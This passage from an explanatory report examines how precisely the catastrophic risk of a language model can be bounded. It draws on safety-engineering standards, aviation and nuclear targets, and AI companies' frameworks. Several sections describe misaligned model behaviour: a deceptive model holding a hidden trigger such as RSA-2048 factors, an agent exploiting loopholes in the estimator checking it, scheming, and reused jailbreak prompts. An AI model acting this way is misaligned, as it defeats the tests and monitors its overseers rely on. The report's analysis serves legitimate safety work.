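An upper bound can be high because it is loose rather than because the system is dangerous. After ten seconds, network A in the earlier table had an upper bound of 2.92% and network B had one of 3.31%. A developer who chose the network with the smaller upper bound would have picked A, which breaks the safety rule almost ten times as often as B. After a minute, the upper bounds were in the correct order, but at ten seconds the developer could not have known that the order would change.

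The bound also depends on the tool used to compute it. For one ACAS Xu network, Li and colleagues report an upper bound of 4.6% with their own method and 12.0% with an older one. If a developer compared two networks using the older tool on one and the newer tool on the other, the difference between the bounds might be due more to the tools than to the networks.

The original argument is about approving a single system, so it does not depend on rankings. To show that one system is safer than another, the developer needs the first system's upper bound to be below the second's lower bound. After a minute, the ranges for A and B still overlapped. After an hour, B's upper bound of 0.29% was below A's lower bound of 1.12%, which proved that B was safer.

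A developer can make a similar mistake when deciding how to spend money on safety. If a hazard has a high bound because nobody has studied it, the best first step may be to study it rather than build defences against it.

### Training a model to have a lower bound

Training a model to reduce the upper bound U may make the model easier to analyse without making it safer. For example, a network that calculated x − x could learn to output 0 directly, which would tighten the bound but leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Similarly, U could fall from 10^-8 to 10^-12 while the true risk p stayed at 10^-13.

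Software engineers have long known that a measure of progress can improve much faster than the software does. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. If a bound added the same amount of risk for every known fault, fixing the 100 rare faults would lower it 100 times as much as fixing the common one, but would prevent only a tenth as many failures.

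A proved bound is still a better training target than an estimate in one respect, because training can push an estimate below the true risk but cannot push a bound below it if the bound is valid for every network. If the bound U falls below the threshold τ, the true risk p is below τ too, even if U fell mostly because the proof became tighter. A developer who trains against the bound may therefore waste effort, but will not approve an unsafe model.

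Bounds from a learned risk estimator lack this protection. Bengio and colleagues ask how a developer could make sure an AI agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator that checks its actions, and leave the question open.

Bounds from testing also need care because the more models a developer tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a p just above τ, and runs the standard clean test on each. Each model has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer would have to allow each model only a 0.25% chance, which takes about twice as many clean queries per model.

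### The cost of refusing

The argument's first premise is that a safety case has to show only that the risk is within the budget. This leaves out what people lose when a decision-maker refuses a safe system. Suppose a system would save 10,000 lives a year, its p is 10^-16, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. The expected death toll from catastrophes is 100 a year. If the best available bound is 10^-13, the decision-maker can rule out only an expected toll above 100,000 a year and will probably refuse. On average, refusing the system would result in 9,900 more deaths a year than deploying it.

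Refusing individual actions also makes an agent less useful. In the gambling experiment, the most cautious checks prevented most explosions because they blocked almost every action. Bengio and colleagues would like a limit on how much such a check can hamper an agent, and suggest that it might learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe actions.

A defender of bounds can answer that the decision-maker chose the budget knowing it would exclude some good systems. A more accurate estimate would help mainly by providing a tighter bound. For example, an estimate of 10^-16 that was accurate to within a factor of 10 would show that p was at most 10^-15 and that the expected death toll was at most 1,000. Any other proof that p was at most 10^-15 would support the same decision.

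However, an upper bound can justify approving a system but not refusing it. With a bound of 10^-13, the decision-maker can't show that the system would do more good than harm, but can't show the opposite either. To show that refusing saves lives, they would need a lower bound on p above 10^-14, where the expected deaths equal the lives the system would save.

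## What if the assumptions behind the estimate are wrong?

A developer who concludes that p is at most 10^-14 has assumed, for example, that the test queries resemble real ones and that the detector recognises catastrophes. If any such assumption is false, p could be far higher, and the 10^-14 figure doesn't account for that possibility.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

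Pr[X] = Pr[X if A] × Pr[A] + Pr[X if not A] × Pr[not A].

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The reader's overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

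Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could also mean an ordinary risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by much more. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Someone who is 90% sure that the paper is mistaken, and that readers should take such reports at face value, should still raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

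Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which put the risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic process below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction.

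AI safety cases may be less reliable than this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about cyber misuse and suggests that high confidence in the individual premises would be very hard to reach, especially for premises about the future. Doubts also add up when an argument needs every premise to be true. With ten independent premises, each 99% likely, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is false.

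### One query and a whole year

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out the worst case. An assessor believes with probability 1 − x that p is at most y, and is unwilling to say anything more. At worst, p is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance that a randomly chosen query leads to catastrophe can therefore be as high as

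x + (1 − x)y.

If the estimate y is 10^-14 and the doubt x is one in 1,000, this is about 10^-3. The doubt is 10^11 times as large as the estimate, so changing y from 10^-14 to 10^-20 makes no practical difference to the result.

Multiplying 10^-3 by 10^12 queries would give a billion expected catastrophes. But the claim is either true or false for the whole year, and the developer does not run a new one in 1,000 risk with every query. Under the same worst case, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N queries is

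x + (1 − x)[1 − (1 − y)^N].

In the example, the risk for the year is about 1.09%. The estimate contributes about 0.99 percentage points and the doubt only 0.1, even though the doubt is much larger than the estimate for a single query.

A developer could bring the total back within the 1% budget by reducing y to 9 × 10^-15. But if x were above 1%, the worst case would exceed the budget even if y were zero. The argument with ten premises would fail for this reason, whatever number it produced.

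### If a wrong argument does limited harm

A flaw in a safety argument is very unlikely to mean that the model would cause a catastrophe on every query. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) therefore assume a chance of failure below 1 if the argument is wrong. In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10^9 demands, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is then about 10^-5, instead of 10^-2 without the second bound.

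This helps much less over a year of 10^12 queries. The table shows how much a one in 1,000 chance that the claim is false adds to the risk, depending on how large p would be in that case.

| p if the claim is false | Added risk for one query | Added risk for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 0.1% |
| 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 0.1% |
| 10^-12 | 10^-15 | 0.06% |
| 10^-13 | 10^-16 | 0.01% |

If the claim is false, reducing p from 1 to one in a million makes a single query a million times safer, but a catastrophe during the year is still practically certain. The yearly risk starts to fall only when p is around 10^-12.

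A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When the two researchers corrected the Brookhaven argument, they obtained an even lower bound, 10^-12 a year. If nine out of ten flawed safety cases described models that were safe anyway, a one-in-1,000 chance that a safety case is flawed would add only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk. A developer would need evidence for that proportion, though, and Ord and colleagues consider the chance of disaster when an argument fails to be the hardest part of their formula to estimate.

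A backup claim is one source of such evidence. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that safety analyses often contain unused material that would support a weaker claim if the main one were false. If a developer is 99% sure that p is at most 10^-15, the worst-case risk for the year is 1.1%. If the developer can also show that, even if that claim is false, there is a 90% chance that p is at most 10^-13, the worst-case risk falls to about 0.28%.

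Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that even modest backup claims can improve the bounds for a system's early operation. A passenger can learn something useful about the next flight from a backup claim of one accident in 10,000 flights, but a claim of one catastrophe in 10,000 queries would be useless for a language model's first year.

### What safe operation adds

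A clean record makes it less likely that the claim was badly wrong. In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Before any operation, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 1.05%. After only 50 clean demands, it falls to 0.057%, but it never falls below the claimed 0.05%. If the assessor also believed there was a 50% chance that the system had no faults, the worst-case chance could fall to 0.019% after 1,000 clean demands, but few people would believe that about a large language model.

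For the language model, the estimate is y = 10^-14. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the assumptions behind it are wrong, the same method gives an added risk on the next query of about 0.00037/n after n clean queries. The added risk falls to the size of the estimate after about 3.7 × 10^10 clean queries, or two weeks of traffic.

The risk over a longer period falls more slowly. At the start, doubt about the assumptions can add at most 0.1% to the following year's risk. After one clean year it can add at most 0.025%, and after ten clean years about 0.0035%.

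The developer gets this evidence only by running the risk. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aircraft regulators can limit that risk by certifying a new type on evidence that supports only, say, its first six months of operation with a small fleet, then using the record from that period to justify the next period.

A pilot of 10 million queries would limit the damage in the same way. If p were really 10^-9, the pilot would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas a full year would almost certainly cause one. But the pilot would also have a 99% chance of ending without one, so a clean result would be only weak evidence against a p of 10^-9. Near misses would be more informative. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the pilot would produce about ten, and the developer could stop before a catastrophe happened.

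All these figures assume that queries succeed or fail independently. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows that without this assumption, an assessor's worst-case confidence can rise at first and then fall towards zero as the number of tests without a failure grows. A long run of successes could also occur because each success makes the next more likely, in which case the run is weaker evidence of how often the system fails.

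### When real queries differ from test queries

In the earlier example of a prompt with three rare properties, the estimate was 8 × 10^-12 if the properties were independent and 2 × 10^-6 if they were correlated. An analyst who thinks there is a 1% chance of that correlation should use the weighted average, which is about 2 × 10^-8. This is 2,500 times the independent estimate, so calculating the independent estimate more precisely would barely change it.

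*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* gives measured examples of how much the choice of prompts can matter. Its method, RareTrap, uses a language model's internal representations of words to turn random numbers into prompts. It then concentrates on the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, while tracking how likely those prompts were to begin with. The table shows the estimated chance that a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. One set of prompts came from the tested model's own word representations, and the other from those of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B.

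| Tested model | Prompts from its own representations | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 55% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the prompts made one estimate almost 60 times lower and another nearly five times higher. Neither set of prompts resembles ordinary conversation. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The researchers therefore present their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

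Even a test that matched average traffic exactly could give an inaccurate estimate for a particular group of users. Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model in a particular use, and cites GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading questions. Someone who asks nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time, compared with about 41% for someone who asks them in the reverse proportion. The format of a prompt can matter as much as its subject. In one experiment that Zhao describes, changing only the format altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

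The differences could be much larger for catastrophes. Suppose one query in a million concerns a dangerous subject and has a 10^-9 chance of leading to catastrophe, while the rest carry no risk. The average p is then 10^-15, a tenth of the threshold. If such queries became 100 times more common, p would rise to 10^-13, ten times the threshold, even though the model had not changed. Testing more queries from the original mix would not reveal this increase. As Zhao notes, extra data reduces sampling error but does not correct for unrepresentative queries or a biased judge.

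Some safety cases state this assumption openly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer must defend, including that the error rate will not drift above a set limit during deployment. Old evidence can still raise confidence after conditions change. In a self-driving example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor has seen 200 clean scenarios in a new setting and is 84.4% confident that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to 89.9%. More evidence from the old setting would add little, because the assessor's assumptions about how the two settings compare limit how far it can raise confidence.

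### Attackers and hidden triggers

Attackers choose their queries deliberately rather than at random. Prompts that cause a catastrophe may be so rare in ordinary traffic that they add almost nothing to p, but someone who finds one can use it repeatedly. If the prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is the entire budget for the year. The Alignment Research Center notes that users may search for such prompts with more resources than the developer's own red team had. Zhao considers attackers outside the statistical model because they adapt to the defences, and recommends worst-case or game-theoretic analysis instead.

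A deceptive model could also wait for an input that the testers cannot produce. In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the risk in real use depends on the chance that somebody finds the number's factors and shows them to the model. If there is a 1% chance that the model has such a trigger and a 5% chance that somebody shows it the factors during the year, the yearly risk is 0.05%. Serving fewer queries would barely reduce this risk, because a single query containing the factors is enough to set off the trigger.

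The Alignment Research Center suggests adding random noise to the training inputs so that the distribution covers a wider range of inputs. With enough noise, it would include every possible input, but most of the inputs that lead to catastrophe would be unrealistic, and a trigger like the factors of an RSA number would remain astronomically unlikely.

### Catastrophes that the detector misses

If a detector catches at least one in ten catastrophes of every kind, p is at most ten times the rate at which the detector raises the alarm. A developer could allow for this by aiming for a measured bound of 10^-15 instead of 10^-14. This correction doesn't work if the detector never recognises some kind of catastrophe, because the tests would not record any catastrophes of that kind. To make such a failure less likely, the Alignment Research Center would give the detector more time than the model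 had, and let it question the model and run its own experiments.

Poor records can also make an estimate wrong. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which were false alarms and which were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who tries to interpret such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret, since a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. A filter that blocks a language model's responses creates the same difficulty, because nobody sees what the blocked responses would have led to.

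### When more precision is worth buying

Let U be the upper bound on p, x the chance that the argument for it fails, and h the chance of a catastrophe during the year if it does. The yearly risk is then at most about

N × U + x × h.

A tighter bound reduces only the first term. The table uses assumed values of 1% for x and 20% for h, so the second term is 0.2%.

| Upper bound U | N × U | Total yearly risk |
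|---|---|---|
| 10^-14 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 10^-15 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10^-16 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| 10^-20 | 0.000001% | 0.2% |

Lowering the bound from 10^-14 to 10^-15 is well worthwhile because it brings the system within the 1% budget. Lowering it from 10^-16 to 10^-20 removes only 0.01 percentage points of risk, while halving x would remove 0.1. Bishop and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude that proving a lower failure rate with the same confidence does not reduce the worst-case risk in early operation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who cited probabilities below 10^-40 when discussing the safety of particle colliders. Given any realistic doubt about the argument, a bound of 10^-20 would have supported the same decision.

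At that point, the developer should spend the money on a second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. Its second is that, even if they did not, black holes capable of quickly destroying the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both, the second argument reduces the doubt only about tenfold.

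The same applies to decisions that weigh benefits against expected harm, where greater precision seemed useful even far below the threshold. In the earlier example, loss of control had an estimated p of 10^-19 and would kill a billion people, giving 100 expected deaths a year. A one in 10,000 chance that p is really 10^-13 would raise this to about 10,000, as many lives as the system was expected to save. The developer would learn more by investigating that possibility than by refining the estimate of 10^-19.

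## What accuracy do safety cases and regulators ask for today?

Engineers in several older industries work to numerical safety targets that testing alone could never confirm. They calculate whether some parts of a design meet the target, and use the target to decide how carefully to build the rest. AI developers and lawmakers mostly rely on standards stated in words rather than numbers.

### Tenfold bands for safety equipment

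IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels, and engineers choose one based on how much risk the system must remove. For systems that operate continuously, each level covers a tenfold range of dangerous failure rates.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one in a year |
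|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 0.9% to 8% |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 0.009% to 0.09% |
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 0.0009% to 0.009% |

For safety purposes, the top of each band is an upper limit, and a lower failure rate is also acceptable. Engineers therefore need to know the failure rate only to the nearest order of magnitude. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay that a former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same practice in the oil industry, where assessors who have to compare hundreds of risks often round each probability to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on.

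On this scale, the language model's 1% yearly budget is undemanding. It amounts to about 1.1 × 10^-6 catastrophes per hour, which falls in level 1. The per-query threshold of 10^-14 looks much stricter only because the service answers about 114 million queries an hour. Engineers normally reserve the higher levels for systems whose failure would do the most harm. For the model to reach level 4, p would have to be below about 9 × 10^-17.

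Engineers show that hardware complies by combining the known failure rates of its components. Software does not wear out, and its faults are design mistakes, so the standard mainly prescribes methods of specifying, writing and checking the code, with stricter methods at higher levels. The link between those methods and a particular failure rate is largely assumed.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that similar levels could help AI developers, but note that engineers have long had reservations about them. They also cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a drop of about one band, but it comes from tests of a single training method. Nobody has a list of training practices that reliably brings a language model down from one band to the next.

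### Aviation's one in a billion

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known target of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft.

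European guidance explains where the number came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

This target comes from dividing a risk budget among hazards, and the guidance says the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The target is an upper bound on the average probability per flight hour. Regulators describe it as "on the order of" 10^-9, so it is precise only to about a factor of ten. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have a 1% yearly chance of each such failure, the same as the language model's budget.

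Engineers show compliance by calculation. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10^10 hours. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This gives some protection if the calculation is wrong.

Software is again an exception, because DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns no failure rate to a program. Certifiers check how the developer wrote, reviewed and tested it, with the most demanding checks for software that could cause a catastrophe. Aviation's numerical target is therefore least informative about software, the part of an aircraft most like a language model.

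### Nuclear error factors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 10^-4 a year. Analysts estimate a plant's rate by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to such an accident, then combining equipment records with expert judgment. They also state how uncertain their estimates are.

They often express the uncertainty as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the possible rates follow a bell curve on a log scale, an error factor of 10 means there is a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of 10 of the median.

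The Commission's guidance compares the mean, not the median, with the benchmark. The mean is about 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.7 times for 10 and 8.5 times for 30. A plant with a median of 5 × 10^-5 would meet the benchmark with an error factor of 3 but exceed it with an error factor of 10. An operator can lower the mean by making the plant safer or by learning enough about it to reduce the uncertainty.

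A system can exceed the risk limit set for it. According to the MIRI essay, NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

### What AI developers promise

Between the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and the end of 2025, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined a probability with a severity.

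Several companies quantified severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept, so an outsider could not work out δ or τ.

The companies also stated their standards for safeguards in words rather than numbers. For one level of capability, Anthropic's framework required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. None of the companies set a limit such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Developers could check a limit like that, at least for a fixed set of attacks. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, the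 rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may do more than it writes down. They work for SaferAI, a risk-management group that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve. But their finding about risk tolerances is easy to check, because it depends on whether a probability appears in the text.

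OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a verbal standard. The company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI applied the higher "Critical" rating for the first time in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It judged that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating describes the model's capabilities, not the likelihood that it will cause harm.

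In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

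OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, the company protects against misuse and misalignment. An outsider cannot tell how much risk remains just from knowing which safeguards are in place.

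### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have laws that refer to these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can show it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the Code, signatories are asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". A developer can therefore comply without giving any figure that an outsider could compare with δ.

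California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the definition sets no numerical threshold for probability. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The threat of fines may discourage precise promises, since a regulator could more easily prove that a developer had exceeded a 1% limit than that it had failed to minimize a risk "sufficiently".

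OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks that both laws address. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new framework also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), lists ISO 42001 among the standards that mainly address AI built for narrow tasks. They argue that general-purpose systems also lack the stable scientific consensus that such standards usually depend on.

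### A score of 0.18 and a limit of 0.25

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. The example includes no margin of error.

The decision would still be right if the true score were up to 0.07 higher than the estimate, or 1.39 times the estimate. OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and an underestimate of that size would reverse the decision. If the score were a failure rate from random tests, somewhat more than 100 tests would show with 95% confidence that it was below 0.25. If the limit were 10^-14 and the estimate were proportionally as close to it, the same confidence would require more than 3,000 years of traffic.

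For decisions based on thresholds, the paper's more detailed guidance recommends carrying the uncertainty in each measurement through to the final result and examining the worst case. Its main case study covers an AI system that replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. In 200 invented cases, the AI and a human reviewer gave inconsistent scores 2.8% of the time, below the limit of 5%. Two human reviewers did so 3.0% of the time.

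The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case in 200, so the trial could not show that the AI was better. The claim was only that the AI was no worse and stayed within the limit, and the paper reports that statistical tests supported this with 95% confidence. But if each case counts as one yes-or-no result, the exact 95% upper bound is about 5.5%, slightly over the limit. So even for a mild and fairly common fault, the conclusion can depend on how the analyst calculates the margin of error.

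### As low as reasonably practicable

Feakins and colleagues explain that British safety law often requires an organisation to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The organisation can stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They recommend the principle for AI partly because any chance of human extinction might otherwise seem infinitely bad, which would rule out every system.

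This requires an estimate of how much each safeguard would reduce the risk. Suppose p is 10^-14, the model answers 10^12 queries a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A monitoring system that halved p would prevent an average of 0.005 catastrophes a year, which is worth $5 billion. If monitoring costs $1 billion a year, and a "grossly disproportionate" cost is one more than ten times the benefit, the developer could refuse it only if the benefit were below $100 million a year. The estimate of p would have to be more than 50 times too high.

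The cost of monitoring can be substantial. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A high upper bound on the risk can block release under a fixed budget, whereas under ALARP it requires the developer to keep adding safeguards. If the developer could show only that p was at most 10^-12, the bound would be too high to justify release under the 1% budget. Under ALARP, the developer could not rule out a benefit of $500 billion a year from the monitoring, and so could not justify leaving it out.

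ALARP still requires regulators to value a catastrophe. If extinction counted as infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability would justify any cost. Meeting ALARP also does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so British regulators combine the principle with numerical limits. Under guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. This limit is 50 times stricter than the 1% budget in the example, and it specifies both a probability and a severity.

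### Building a number from expert judgment

Murray and colleagues propose a way to produce such figures for AI. They divide a risk into scenarios, such as a criminal group using a model to attack a company. For each scenario, experts estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The experts make these estimates first without AI and then for increasingly capable models, using the models' performance on standard test tasks as a guide.

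The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers and revise them. A computer fits a probability distribution to each estimate, draws a value from each distribution and calculates the total risk. Repeating the draws and calculation many times produces a range of possible results. From this range, a developer might conclude with 90% confidence that expected yearly damage is above $1 billion. The range could also provide an upper bound.

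This bound would depend on the experts and on the model of the attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, because the experts give their uncertainty about an average, not the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling these events separately. For simplicity, they also leave out a standard term for unlisted routes to harm, so any missing route makes the estimate too low.

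Researchers have begun to check the inputs to risk estimates. In one trial, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts can notice large mistakes in a familiar field, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to draw on. The process can also take specialists up to a month of part-time work per scenario, so Murray and colleagues tested language models as substitute experts. The models' answers closely followed those of one of two human groups.

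### Words or numbers

A developer can defend verbal ratings by arguing that a number would imply knowledge nobody has. Refinery engineers have decades of failure records, while AI companies, in the MIRI essay's words, "have benchmarks". Feakins and colleagues consider qualitative argument an accepted method in safety engineering, and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as language models. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise vague commitments, accept that some discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain.

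A verbal rating can also be enough to make a decision. OpenAI did not need to know p to decide that a model able to attack well-protected systems on its own required stronger safeguards. An invented probability would not have improved that decision, and could have delayed it while people argued over the number.

Words are much less useful for describing the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A risk described as "very low" could be a one in a million chance of catastrophe per query, which would mean an average of a million catastrophes in a year of 10^12 queries. A decision-maker cannot multiply a word by the number of queries or add it to the risk from another hazard. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards, which is harder to notice if only the meaning of "acceptable" changes.

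Murray and colleagues argue that numbers also help people discover their mistakes. If modellers predict a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and no rise follows, they have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to disprove. This is a good reason to use numbers for frequent harms, but a weaker one for catastrophes, because a year without a catastrophe is likely under a forecast of either 0.1% or 1% a year.

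The MIRI essay says its author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions, and accepts that any figure would bring bad publicity. It contrasts this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the first atomic bomb project, who decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. If Compton's limit were the risk budget for a year of 10^12 queries, τ would be 3 × 10^-18.

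Developers could also give a range instead of a word or a precise figure. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, much like safety integrity levels. A band such as "between 0.1% and 1% a year" allows for considerable uncertainty but is still specific enough to be wrong, and a regulator can compare it with a limit. The developer would still need evidence that the risk is no higher than the top of the band.
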